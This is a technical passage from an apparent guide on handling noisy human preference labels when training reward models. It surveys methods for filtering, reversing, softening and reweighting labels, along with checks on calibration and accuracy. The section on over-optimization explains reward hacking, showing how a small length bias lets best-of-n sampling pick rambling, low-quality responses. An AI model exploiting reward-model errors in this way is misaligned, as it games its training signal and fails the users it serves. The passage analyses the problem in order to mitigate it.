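A developer can also record how long each choice takes, at almost no cost. People generally decide faster when one option is much better. Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) use such signals in *ResponseRank* to learn the strength of preferences, but warn that response times and agreement between raters are often noisy and confounded with other factors.

Response times could add information about how strong a preference is. In the drift–diffusion model, a standard psychological model of quick decisions, evidence accumulates until one option is far enough ahead. Choices then follow the same logistic curve as in Bradley–Terry, and the average decision time, relative to the time for a tie, is tanh(gap/2) / (gap/2), which falls as the reward gap widens.

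| Reward gap | Win probability | Decision time relative to a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 92% |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 20% |

Votes split almost identically at gaps of 5 and 10, while decision times still differ by a factor of two. Response times could therefore help most on clear pairs, but they add almost nothing near a tie.

For text, reading takes up most of the recorded time. A rater might need two minutes to read a pair of long answers and a few seconds to choose between them. A short time could also mean that the rater skimmed. A developer who wants to use response times should compare each rater's times only with that rater's other times on pairs of similar length, and first check on pairs with repeated votes that faster choices go with more lopsided splits.

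## Filtering, correcting and down-weighting labels already collected

A developer who suspects many of the labels in a finished dataset but can't afford to replace them all can drop a doubtful label, reverse it, soften it or give it less weight in training. Each method helps with some causes of bad labels and does harm with others. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupted good labels, so the results depend on which labels they chose to corrupt.

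### What noise and filtering did to a small model

Gao and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2024 on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. For each task they trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true rewards. They used this gold reward model to label the data and later to evaluate the results. A small language model with 770 million parameters generated eight responses to each prompt. They grouped the responses into four pairs, added noise to the labels and trained the language model on the pairs with DPO.

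| Kind of noise | How a label goes wrong | Pairs it affects most | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Every label has the same chance of being reversed | None in particular | Slips |
| Stochastic | The choice follows Bradley–Terry, with the gap divided by a "temperature" | Close pairs | Raters' uncertainty |
| Gaussian | Each response's score gets a random error, and the higher score wins | Close pairs | Labels from an imperfect reward model |

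The win rate is the share of test prompts on which the gold model scored the trained model's response above the original model's. Below a noise rate of 30%, each extra 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The factor of 1 − 2ε for random flips helps to explain the difference. Going from 10% to 20% flips reduces that factor by a quarter, but going from 40% to 45% halves it. At 45% noise, the trained model still won more than half of its comparisons. With completely random labels it won less than half, so training made the model worse.

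The three kinds of noise did about equal harm at the same rate. This is surprising because stochastic and Gaussian noise mostly reverse labels on close pairs, where choosing the worse response loses little reward. The explanation may be that win rate counts small and large improvements equally, so it can't show whether one kind of noise reduces reward less than another.

Judging by the temperatures that Gao and colleagues list for each noise rate, simulated raters at a temperature of 1, which is plain Bradley–Terry, would disagree with the gold model on about 21% of the summary pairs and 29% of the dialogue pairs. This supports the earlier point that close calls alone can produce noise rates between 20% and 30%, provided the gold model's scores are on the right scale.

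They then tried to reduce the harm caused by the noise. Neither a stronger KL penalty nor dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, helped, and both sometimes made results worse. Filtering worked better. They calculated the gold model's confidence in each pair, σ(gap), and kept only pairs above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8, which corresponds to a gap of 1.4, removed more than half of the pairs but still raised win rates at every noise rate under stochastic and Gaussian noise. At 0.99, too few pairs remained, and performance fell.

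Filtering helped under stochastic noise because it removed the pairs where errors cluster. In the summary task, for example, 20% stochastic noise requires a temperature of 0.9. At that temperature, a pair exactly at the 0.8 threshold has an 18% chance of a reversed label, and every clearer pair has a lower chance. Under random noise, clear and close pairs are equally likely to have reversed labels, so filtering left the noise rate unchanged and brought no benefit.

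This failure also shows that the filter used only the size of the gap, not the recorded label. It would have found every random flip if it had compared the label with the gold model's choice. But a developer with a gold model could relabel the whole dataset. In practice, the developer has only a reward model trained on the same doubtful labels, and the experiment doesn't show how well a filter works with such a model.

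### Letting reward models vote on the labels

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the HH-RLHF data, each with the pairs in a different order. They defined a pair's preference strength as the recorded winner's reward score minus the loser's, averaged over the ten models.

The strength was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the recorded loser higher even though they had trained on that label. In the most extreme example, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The recorded winner is "That's a tough one," while the loser gives a paragraph of sensible advice, and the average gap was −5.9. The paper's example of an ambiguous pair is the two replies about a running routine.

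To check the measure, they had GPT-4 label held-out pairs and sorted the pairs by strength into groups of 500. They also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the training data.

| Preference strength | GPT-4 agrees with the recorded label | Reward model trained on such pairs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16% | Below chance on held-out pairs (bottom 20% of the data) |
| Near zero | 54% | About chance (next 20%) |
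| Highest | 96% | Good, but not the best (top 10%) |

These results suggest reversing labels with a clearly negative strength, softening labels near zero and keeping the rest. Reversing the labels in the bottom 20% turned them into useful training data. If GPT-4's judgments of the lowest group are correct, reversal cuts that group's error rate from 84% to 16%. In the middle group it would raise the error rate from 46% to 54%, so reversal makes sense only where a label is more likely wrong than right.

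The researchers proposed softening ambiguous labels, but in the main comparison they softened labels with a preference strength below zero, which they considered incorrect. The proposal therefore went largely untested. They trained language models with the repaired reward models and had GPT-4 compare the responses with those of a model trained on the original labels. Some versions also used a margin based on preference strength.

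| Repair | Harmful prompts: wins / losses | Ordinary prompts: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Margin only | 22% / 6% | 21% / 21% |
| Reverse the lowest 10% | 66% / 10% | 20% / 20% |
| Reverse the lowest 10%, with margin | 59% / 6% | 28% / 16% |
| Soften labels below zero, with margin | 69% / 7% | 24% / 16% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Repairing labels helped a great deal on harmful prompts. On ordinary prompts, even the lead of 28 to 16 could be chance, because the comparison used only 100 prompts. Reward models trained on the repaired labels also made reinforcement learning steadier. Without a KL penalty, the language model drifted steadily from its starting point, but with the original reward model the drift accelerated and fluctuated late in training.

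The main risk is again that the models share an error, since all ten were trained on the same labels and differed only in training order. Suppose most raters favour long answers. All ten models learn to do the same, and when a careful rater prefers a short, correct answer, the models' vote reverses that label. GPT-4 is a more independent check, but it may favour long answers too.

The reward models trained without reversing or softening labels were the most accurate on held-out pairs with the original human labels. Wang and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to noise, but a model can't predict random errors on pairs it has never seen. If it predicts held-out human labels better, it has learned something systematic about the raters, whether a real preference or a shared bias. Reversing and softening labels may partly have moved the reward model away from the raters' judgments and towards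 GPT-4's.

### Softening a label without new votes

Label smoothing is the simplest way to soften a label. It uses the soft-label loss described earlier, with the same target of 1 − α for every recorded winner. This loss is lowest at a gap of log((1 − α)/α), which is 2.2 for α = 0.1 and 1.4 for α = 0.2. A larger gap raises the loss, which limits how far the reward model can memorize a label. In the experiments with ten reward models, smoothing combined with a margin helped even on the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences. Without them, training loss on these pairs fell quickly to zero while the loss on held-out pairs rose.

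When a developer softens a label that rests on one vote, a natural target is the chance that another rater would choose the recorded winner. This is the rate at which two raters agree on pairs of that kind. If raters agree on 52% of comparisons between paraphrases, the recorded winner gets a target of 0.52.

However, softening labels can almost erase a weak but real preference. Suppose raters prefer replies with a direct opening 55% of the time, and nothing else distinguishes the replies. Over many pairs, the original labels average 0.55 in favour of direct openings, and the reward model correctly learns a reward gap of 0.2. Two raters agree on 50.5% of these pairs. If the developer uses that agreement rate to soften every label, giving the chosen reply a target of 0.505 instead of 1, the average target for direct openings falls to 0.5005 and the learned gap falls to 0.002.

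Softening therefore helps when the model memorizes individual near-ties, which is more likely after several passes over the data, because it prevents the model from learning large gaps from random choices. If the model makes one pass and fits held-out pairs about as well as training pairs, the original labels already average out, and softening only removes weak preferences. Using real vote shares as labels avoids this problem because their average is correct.

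### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If labels flip at random at a known rate, a developer can correct the loss. *Provably Robust DPO* does this for DPO, and the same derivation works for a reward model. Write L(A) for the ordinary loss on a label that says A won and L(B) for the loss on the opposite label. We want corrected losses, C(A) and C(B), whose average over the random flips equals the ordinary loss on the true choice. With a flip rate of ε,

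(1 − ε) C(A) + ε C(B) = L(A)

(1 − ε) C(B) + ε C(A) = L(B).

Multiply the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtract. Since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, the result is

C(A) = [(1 − ε) L(A) − ε L(B)] / (1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.2, the weights are 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 on the recorded label and −0.2/0.6 = −0.33 on its reverse. Because the second weight is negative, the loss falls as the model makes the reverse label less probable. Smoothing gives the reverse label a positive weight, so it shrinks the learned gap between the two responses, whereas this correction restores it.

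The correction increases variance. When the model gives both responses an equal chance of being preferred, an ordinary label moves the gap up or down with a gradient of size 0.5. With the correction at ε = 0.2, the gradient is 0.83, so the variance is 2.8 times as high. At ε = 0.4 it is 25 times as high. Flips multiply the number of labels needed by the same factors, and the correction adds no information about which response is better. With one flip rate for every pair and unlimited data, it restores the size of the gaps without changing the ranking.

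A flexible model can also exploit the corrected loss. Since L(B) = L(A) + d, where d is A's score minus B's, the formula simplifies to

C(A) = L(A) − d × ε/(1 − 2ε).

On a pair with a single label, the corrected loss keeps falling without limit as the gap between the two responses' scores grows, whereas the ordinary loss levels off at zero. A developer who uses the correction should therefore stop training early or limit the size of the scores.

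The derivation assumes that each pair has a correct label that the flip concealed, but a near-tie has no correct label to recover. If raters split 50–50 on the two sentences about boiling water, flipping some of the labels leaves the split at 50–50, and the correction only increases each random label's influence on training.

If the developer mistakes close calls for flips, the correction does more damage on clear pairs. Suppose raters never slip but disagree with an expert on 20% of pairs, and the developer enters ε = 0.2. The correction divides each win probability's distance from 0.5 by 0.6. For a pair with a true gap of 1, this raises the win probability from 0.73 to 0.88 and the gap to 2.0. For a pair with a win probability of 0.9, the corrected probability is 1.17, which is impossible, and the loss drives the gap towards infinity. The safest way to estimate ε is from repeated votes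 on pairs with an obvious winner, where nearly all disagreement comes from slips.

### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip rate vary from pair to pair. Their method, FA-DPO, predicts it with a logistic regression on six features. These are the average and the difference, across the two responses, of length, of probability under the language model, and of the reward that DPO implicitly assigns. The program places the predicted rate ε inside the logarithm:

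loss = −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)],

where p is the model's probability for the recorded winner. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating the flip-rate model. It starts with the flip rates, because networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize errors.

The losses differ most in how they treat a surprising label. The table shows how strongly one label pulls at ε = 0.2, and the gap each method would learn from unlimited labels on a pair with a true gap of 2.2. A negative pull is towards the response recorded as the loser.

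| Loss | Model gives the label 10% | 50% | 90% | Gap learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Smoothed (α = 0.2) | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.6 |
| Robust DPO | 1.23 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 2.2 |
| FA-DPO | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 2.2 |

Robust DPO and FA-DPO have the same target gap, but robust DPO updates the model most strongly on labels to which the model assigns low probability, while FA-DPO treats those labels as probable flips. FA-DPO gives a label no weight when its predicted flip rate is 50%, and trains on the reversed label when the rate is higher.

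Xu and colleagues tested the method on artificially flipped labels. They first removed UltraFeedback pairs with nearly equal scores, about 30% of the training data. They then generated a random function of a pair's features and reversed every label for which its output exceeded 0.8. Accuracy in the table is the share of clean test pairs that the trained model ranks correctly. For the win rate, another language model compares the trained model's responses with those of the model before DPO.

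| Model, UltraFeedback data | Labels reversed | Accuracy: DPO / FA-DPO | Win rate: DPO / FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | None | 68.2% / 73.1% | 67.0% / 66.9% |
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 40% | 51.9% / 70.8% | 64.4% / 69.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 20% | 73.9% / 78.8% | 62.9% / 65.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 40% | 65.0% / 78.9% | 56.1% / 68.5% |

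With Llama, FA-DPO was as accurate with 40% of labels reversed as with 20%, which suggests the flips were easy to detect. Pairs with the same features always flipped together, and FA-DPO is designed to detect this kind of rule. The researchers made the task harder by giving it only the length features, but real labeling errors don't follow such a regular pattern. The first row is the only one without artificial flips, and in that row, higher accuracy didn't lead to better responses.

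More fundamentally, one label per pair can't distinguish flipped labels from close calls. If raters choose A over B in 60% of similar pairs, the true win probability may be 0.6 with no flips, or 0.9 with a flip rate of 37.5%. Both explanations fit the data equally well, but the reward gap is 0.4 in the first case and 2.2 in the second. FA-DPO's guarantee for the estimated flip rates assumes that the model already gives the true win probabilities.

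*CleanRM* uses a small set of trusted labels to settle this. It works with feedback on single responses, such as likes and clicks, and estimates two error rates for each response, μ for a good response recorded as bad and ν for a bad one recorded as good. From a recorded label r of 1 (good) or 0 (bad), it calculates an estimate of the true label:

(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3, a recorded "good" becomes 1.17 and a recorded "bad" becomes −0.5, neither of which is a possible label. If half of such responses are truly good, 60% get the label "good", and the corrected values average 0.6 × 1.17 − 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 0.5, which matches the true share.

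To find the two rates, the program compares these estimates with the trusted labels on similar responses. It uses optimal transport, a method that matches two sets of items so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Here the mismatch between two responses is small if they are similar in meaning and their labels agree. The program adjusts the error rates to minimize the total mismatch. It then trains the reward model with a version of the corrected loss above that allows the two rates to differ. The paper reports that both the reward models and the language models trained with them are better than those from earlier denoising methods.

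*CleanRM*'s guarantee that the corrected loss is right on average holds only if the estimated rates are right, and those estimates depend on whose labels the developer trusts. The paper illustrates noise with two replies, one offering practical help and the other empathy. It assumes that the true preference is for practical help and treats votes for empathy as noise. The two replies to the woman whose dog has died raise the same disagreement. If the trusted labels come from people who value practical help, *CleanRM* will learn to correct the votes of everyone who wants comfort.

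### Dropping or down-weighting suspicious labels

Two other methods from 2026 don't try to recover a correct label. Pan and colleagues' SelectiveRM uses optimal transport to decide which labels to leave out. It matches recorded labels to the reward model's current predictions, and the penalty for a match is high if the label and the prediction disagree or if the responses they belong to differ in meaning. SelectiveRM has to match only a fixed share of the labels, so it leaves out those with the highest penalties and trains on the rest.

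Suppose ten similar responses explain how to boil an egg, and nine are labelled "good" and one "bad". The reward model predicts "good" for all ten. Because it doesn't predict "bad" for any similar response, the "bad" label is a candidate for removal. If that response is bad for a reason the comparison of meanings misses, such as a wrong cooking time, the program removes a correct and valuable label.

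Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM in the experiment with artificial flips described earlier, which used ratings of single responses reduced to "good" or "bad". The table gives the mean squared error on clean test data.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best earlier method | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

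SelectiveRM clearly beat ordinary training but was only slightly better than the best earlier method. On HelpSteer, leaving out labels, without comparing their meanings, cut the error to 0.065, so most of the benefit didn't require the more elaborate matching. Language models trained with the resulting rewards also scored higher on safety tests. One based on Qwen2.5-7B improved from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench, a test of whether models resist harmful requests.

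The developer has to choose what share of the labels to keep, and in the experiments the best share was roughly one minus the flip rate. A developer who relied on the 39% estimate for HH-RLHF would discard 39% of the dataset, including many correct labels. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may fail when errors are as consistent as correct labels, as they would be if raters shared a bias.

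Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, give every label some weight. Their method, GAPO, tests how easily the model would change its mind about each pair:

1. It takes a batch of pairs and calculates how far the model favours each recorded winner.
2. It finds the small change to the model's parameters that would most reduce the average preference for the recorded winners.
3. It tries out this change and measures how far the preference falls on each pair.
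4. It returns to the original parameters and trains on the batch, giving less weight to pairs on which the preference fell furthest.

The weight depends only on this fall. A surprising label therefore doesn't automatically pull harder, as it does in ordinary DPO.

Cho and colleagues tested GAPO with labels flipped artificially, either at random or in favour of shorter responses. On Anthropic's data, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GAPO ranked test pairs more accurately than the other methods under both kinds of flip. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and measured its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

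| Method | Original labels | 20% random flips |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 32.1% | 25.1% |
| Dr. DPO, an earlier method for noisy labels | — | 27.4% |
| GAPO | 35.7% | 27.8% |

GAPO beat SimPO by 3.6 points with the original labels and by 2.7 with some labels flipped, so in this test it was a better training method but no more resistant to noise. Its 0.4-point lead over Dr. DPO is within the variation between training runs.

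GAPO's protection is limited because its weights only weakly separate reversed labels from correct ones. By the end of the first pass over the data, reversed labels had on average 17% less weight than correct ones, which lowers the effective flip rate from 20% to about 17%. Even among the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, only 30% had reversed labels. Each training step also takes about twice as long as with SimPO.

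### Matching the treatment to the cause

No published experiment compares these treatments on human labels whose errors have known causes. The table follows from what each method assumes.

| Cause | What to do with the existing labels | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | Use the share of votes, or a target of ½ if the model memorizes such pairs | Reversing labels or correcting for flips |
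| Slips spread evenly over all pairs | Correct the loss, with a rate measured on clear pairs; below about 5%, leave the labels alone | Filtering by the size of the gap |
| Slips concentrated in one group, such as long responses or one rater's work | Check a sample, then use a separate flip rate for the group or drop it | One flip rate for the whole dataset |
| Different tastes or values | Keep every vote | Any method that removes labels for contradicting the majority |
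| No opinion | Drop the labels | Reversing them |
| A bias that most raters share | Collect new labels with different raters or instructions | Letting models trained on the same labels vote |

Leaving a 5% flip rate uncorrected is reasonable because flips at that rate raise the number of labels needed by only about 23%, and no correction can remove that increase.

### A worked example with 1,000 pairs

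Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs with one vote each. All the numbers here are invented. The developer trains several reward models, each on a different part of the data, and scores each pair using only the models that were not trained on it. The developer then uses these scores to sort the pairs into four groups.

The models confidently agree with the label on 600 pairs. The models might all be wrong in the same way, so the developer collects four new votes on each of 50 random pairs from this group. The new votes go at least 3–1 against the label on two of the 50, an error rate of about 4%. In both of those pairs, the recorded winner was much longer than the other response. The developer keeps all the other labels in the group. Two cases don't prove a bias toward length, but they are a good reason to collect more votes on pairs where one response is much longer.

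On 250 pairs, the models all predict a gap near zero. Fifty of these involve personal advice, so the developer checks them separately, collecting four new votes on each of 20 advice pairs and 40 other pairs. Two of the raters for each pair judge it again later. In both groups, different raters agree with each other about half the time. On the other pairs, raters also repeat their own choice only about half the time, so these are near-ties and get a target of ½. On the advice pairs, raters repeat their own choice 82% of the time, which suggests that they disagree because they hold different values, so the developer keeps all the votes on these pairs.

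The models disagree on 50 pairs. This disagreement is no reason to doubt the labels, which may be especially useful because the models have little other information for judging these pairs. The developer leaves the labels unchanged.

That leaves 100 pairs on which the models confidently contradict the label. The developer collects four new votes on each. Suppose that 60 of these labels are slips, 20 are correct exceptions to the usual pattern, and 20 are on exact ties. If raters pick the better response 90% of the time on the first two kinds, the expected results are:

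| New votes | Slips | Correct exceptions | Ties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3–1 against the label | 57 | 0 | 6 | 63 |
| 2–2 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| At least 3–1 for the label | 0 | 19 | 6 | 25 |

The developer can't see which column a pair belongs to, but can treat every pair the same way, by replacing its label with the share of new votes each response received. This reverses nearly all the slips, keeps the exceptions and gives the ties an average target of ½. The share should exclude the original vote, because the developer chose these pairs for having a vote that looked wrong.

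Automatically reversing all 100 labels would have corrected 60 slips but made 20 correct labels wrong. Those 20 may be the most useful in the dataset, because the reward model can learn from them where its usual pattern fails.

The checks take 960 votes, almost as many as the original dataset contains. For 100,000 pairs, the two random samples could stay the same size, but four votes on each of the 10,000 contradicted pairs would take 40,000. The developer could instead check a few hundred of them and apply one treatment to the rest. With the proportions above, a new rater would side with the recorded winner on 34% of these pairs, so reversed labels would have an average edge of 0.16. Labels on a pair with a win probability of 0.9 have an edge of 0.40. Since the value of a label grows roughly with the square of the edge, each reversed label would be worth about a sixth as much as a label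 on such a pair. Reversing them all would also reverse 2,000 correct exceptions, so dropping the unchecked pairs is safer.

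## Checking what the noise does to the reward model and the trained policy

After training the reward model, the developer needs to know how much label noise it has learned and how that noise affects the policy, the language model trained on its scores. Accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor guide on its own because it averages over pairs, while policy training favors the responses with the highest scores, including some that score high only because the reward model is wrong.

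### How optimization selects small errors

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the program outputs the one with the highest score. Suppose that 5% of a model's recipes end with a summary, which makes them neither better nor worse. By chance, the labels on these near-ties leaned towards summaries, and the reward model now scores them 0.05 too high. That error changes a predicted win probability from 50% to 51%, so an accuracy test would hardly register it. Its effect on best-of-64 sampling depends on how much the recipes differ in true quality:

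| Standard deviation of the true rewards | Share of chosen recipes with a summary |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% |
| 0.1 | 14% |
| 0 | 96% |

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them. When all the recipes are equally good, the error therefore determines which one is chosen, but when quality varies widely, it only affects choices between recipes of similar quality. KL-penalized training also depends on the size of the gaps. With β at 0.1, the share of summaries would rise from 5% to 8% in all three rows.

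Users lose nothing from the extra summaries. The danger is an error that grows with some feature of the response, such as the bonus of 0.22 per 100 words in the earlier length-bias example. Suppose the true rewards of ordinary responses average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores these responses perfectly. One response in 1,000 has 3,200 extra words of rambling. Its true reward is −2, but the length bonus raises its score to about 5. Only 0.2% of random pairs include such a response, so the reward model's accuracy is still at least 99.8%.

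| Responses sampled (n) | Average true reward of the chosen response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | −2.0 |

Researchers call this over-optimization, or reward hacking: beyond some point, a higher score brings a lower true reward.

Random errors are less harmful. If they are normally distributed, independent of quality and have half the standard deviation of the true rewards, the reward model ranks 85% of pairs correctly. The response chosen by best-of-16 then scores 1.97 standard deviations of the true reward above average, of which 1.58 is real and 0.39 is error. As the number of sampled responses grows, the true reward of the chosen response keeps rising, but more slowly than its score.

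### How much reward noisy comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on how much true reward a policy can gain over its starting point:

gain ≤ s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2fM)})

Here s is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons, and f is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. The theorem assumes that true rewards are normally distributed and independent.

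Both terms inside the brackets are simple to derive. Shifting a normal distribution up by d standard deviations produces a KL divergence of d²/2, so a divergence of K allows a shift of at most √(2K) standard deviations. The comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2fM are relevant to the prompt, and the best of that many random draws lies at most about √(2 log(2fM)) standard deviations above average. The smaller term sets the limit, so doubling the data raises the useful KL divergence by only about 0.7. Even with f = 1, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

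The same upper limit applies to noisy labels. Noise matters for how much of the gain a developer can be sure of getting. The theorem for noisy preferences uses Bradley–Terry with the reward gap divided by a noise scale, b, and its guarantee shrinks by a factor that depends only on b/s, the noise relative to the spread of true rewards. A formula from the proof shows why the ratio matters. It gives the average gain from choosing between two random responses on the strength of one label:

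| Noise relative to spread (b/s) | Average gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56s |
| 0.5 | 0.48s |
| 1 | 0.36s |
| 2 | 0.22s |

If the spread s starts equal to b and then halves while the noise stays the same, the gain falls from 0.36 to 0.11 times the original spread.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that with enough comparisons, noisy labels support nearly the same gain as perfect ones. But when b = s, the proof's allowance for ranking errors falls below s only after more than 10⁷⁰ comparisons. The allowance is a cautious bound, so real losses may be much smaller, but the theorem can't be used to estimate how much noise reduces the gain in a dataset of ordinary size.

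The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards. A 4-billion-parameter language model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. They then used each one for best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest true reward reached at any n.

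This peak grew roughly as √(log M). For a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters and noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted with an R² of 0.992, against 0.803 for √M. The researchers then drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them. √(log M) still fitted well (R² of 0.951), but log M fitted about as well (0.954). The results were similar when they replaced best-of-n with an approximation of the ideal KL-penalized policy.

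So noise did not change the pattern, in which each further gain takes many times more data. R² measures how closely the points follow a curve, not how high the curve is, so these figures don't show how much the noise lowered the reward. The experiments also used no human labels and did not train a policy.

### Whether near-ties multiply during training

As a policy improves, its responses may become more similar in quality. More of its new comparisons would then be near-ties, the labels would be noisier relative to the spread in quality, and small errors in the reward model would have more influence on which responses training favours.

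Whether this happens depends partly on the training method. If true rewards are normally distributed, training a policy to imitate best-of-16 choices shrinks the standard deviation of its rewards to about 54% of the original. If the reward model is also accurate, the ideal KL-penalized policy raises the average reward and leaves the standard deviation unchanged.

Real rewards aren't exactly normal. Aouad and colleagues plotted the scores for four prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail below the average than above it. With that shape, KL-penalized training should narrow the spread at first, because the good responses are bunched together. Their noisy labels also suggest that responses from one instruction-tuned model are already often close in quality, since the worse response won 33.6% of the time. That result describes only one model at one point in time, though, and the figure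 depends on the scale of the 70-billion-parameter model's scores.

New comparisons can still be useful when more of them are near-ties. In the iterative DPO experiment by Chen and colleagues, drawing both responses from the current model worked slightly better than drawing one from the current model and one from the original. A developer can track how common near-ties are by collecting five votes on each of 200 new pairs in every round of training and comparing the share of 3–2 splits across rounds.

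### A reward model designed to resist noise

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to make the reward model itself less sensitive to bad labels. Their method, BNRM, builds each reward from 1,024 factors:

reward = sum over factors of (strength in this response × overall weight)

The strengths and weights can't be negative, and the training loss includes a penalty meant to push most of them towards zero. Limiting the reward model to a few factors is intended to leave less room for accidental ones, such as length. BNRM also treats the strengths and weights as uncertain and draws them at random during training.

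They tested it by reversing 25% of the training labels at random. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, Unified-Feedback.

| Model and number of training pairs | Ordinary training: original / noisy labels | BNRM: original / noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1, 2 billion parameters, 40,000 | 68.8% / 66.0% | 74.2% / 71.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters, 40,000 | 74.5% / 71.2% | 77.2% / 74.6% |
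| Gemma 1, 2 billion parameters, 400,000 | 72.1% / 69.5% | 77.0% / 74.4% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters, 400,000 | 76.6% / 74.5% | 78.8% / 77.4% |

BNRM was more accurate than ordinary training in every row, but it already had most of that lead with the original labels. The noise lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 3.3 points for ordinary training and by 1.4 to 2.6 points for BNRM. The comparison is also confounded, because BNRM's learning rate was five times the baselines'. In two of the four noisy settings, an earlier method called GRM was more accurate on these pairs than BNRM applied to the ordinary reward model.

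In a best-of-n test with n up to 405, a separate reward model scored BNRM's choices higher than the ordinary reward model's choices. Duan and colleagues also used BNRM to train two 8-billion-parameter policies with reinforcement learning, without adding label noise. They report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over the starting models on eight benchmarks, but the individual scores they list give average gains of only 7.5 and 0.2 points. About two thirds of the larger gain comes from a single trivia test.

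### Accuracy by size of gap

The first check on a new reward model is its accuracy, which has a ceiling when the test labels are noisy. If half of the test pairs are clear and the other half are coin flips, a perfect reward model gets every clear pair right and half of the others:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%

A reward model that scores 72% on this test set is therefore right on 94% of the clear pairs. If raters pick the better response in only 90% of the clear pairs, the accuracy ceiling drops to 70%.

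In general, the ceiling is one half plus the average edge. A developer who knows only how often two raters agree can still bound the ceiling, which is at least the agreement rate and at most ½ + √((agreement − ½)/2). With 73% agreement, it lies between 73% and 84%. Of the two datasets compared earlier, the one with the same p on every pair is at the top of this range and the other is at the bottom.

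Accuracy is more informative when measured separately for clear and close pairs. With five votes per pair, the developer can use four to sort the pairs and the fifth to test the reward model. Accuracy near 50% on pairs that split 2–2 is normal. If the fifth rater agrees with four unanimous raters 95% of the time but the reward model agrees with them only 80% of the time, something is wrong. The developer should look for reversed labels among the clear training pairs, then collect more labels on the kinds of pairs that the model gets wrong.

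Clear pairs can also expose a reward model's bias toward style. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, has a "hard" section in which the worse response is longer and better formatted. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that scored 88.9% on the easy section and 42.1% on the hard one, which is worse than guessing. The best model on the list scored 97.6% and 93.5%. A large drop between sections is a reason to revisit the rater instructions and balance the training pairs by length.

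### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if responses it gives a 60% chance of winning win 60% of the time. To check this, the developer groups held-out pairs by predicted win probability and counts the wins in each group. One vote per pair is enough, and with 400 pairs in a group the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points.

If responses predicted to win 90% of the time win only 70%, the reward model's gaps are too large. It has learned a gap of 2.2 where the votes support 0.85. Training the policy on these rewards is like dividing β by 2.6, so the policy drifts further than the developer intended. Possible causes include memorizing near-ties, training on majority labels, using large margins and correcting for label flips that didn't happen. Repeated passes over the data may also be a cause, though not in every case. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found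 that eight of the 18 best reward models they trained had made two passes.

If responses that the reward model gives a 60% chance of winning actually win 75% of the time, the gaps between its scores are too small, which suggests label smoothing, labelling mistakes or guessing on ties. If all the gaps are off by the same factor, dividing every score by that factor fixes the problem without retraining. Otherwise, the developer should revisit the loss and the labelling format.

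Good calibration doesn't prove that a reward model is useful. A model that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated if the order of the responses is random.

### Score gaps on known ties

The developer should also test the reward model on pairs that are known to be ties, such as paraphrases or pairs on which repeated votes split evenly. The most important check is whether the errors share a direction. If the model gives tied responses very different scores but favours longer and shorter ones equally often, it has probably memorized noise, and the developer should record ties as half-wins. If it scores the longer response 0.3 higher on average, training with β at 0.1 multiplies that response's odds by about 20. A consistent preference like this requires new labels or different instructions.

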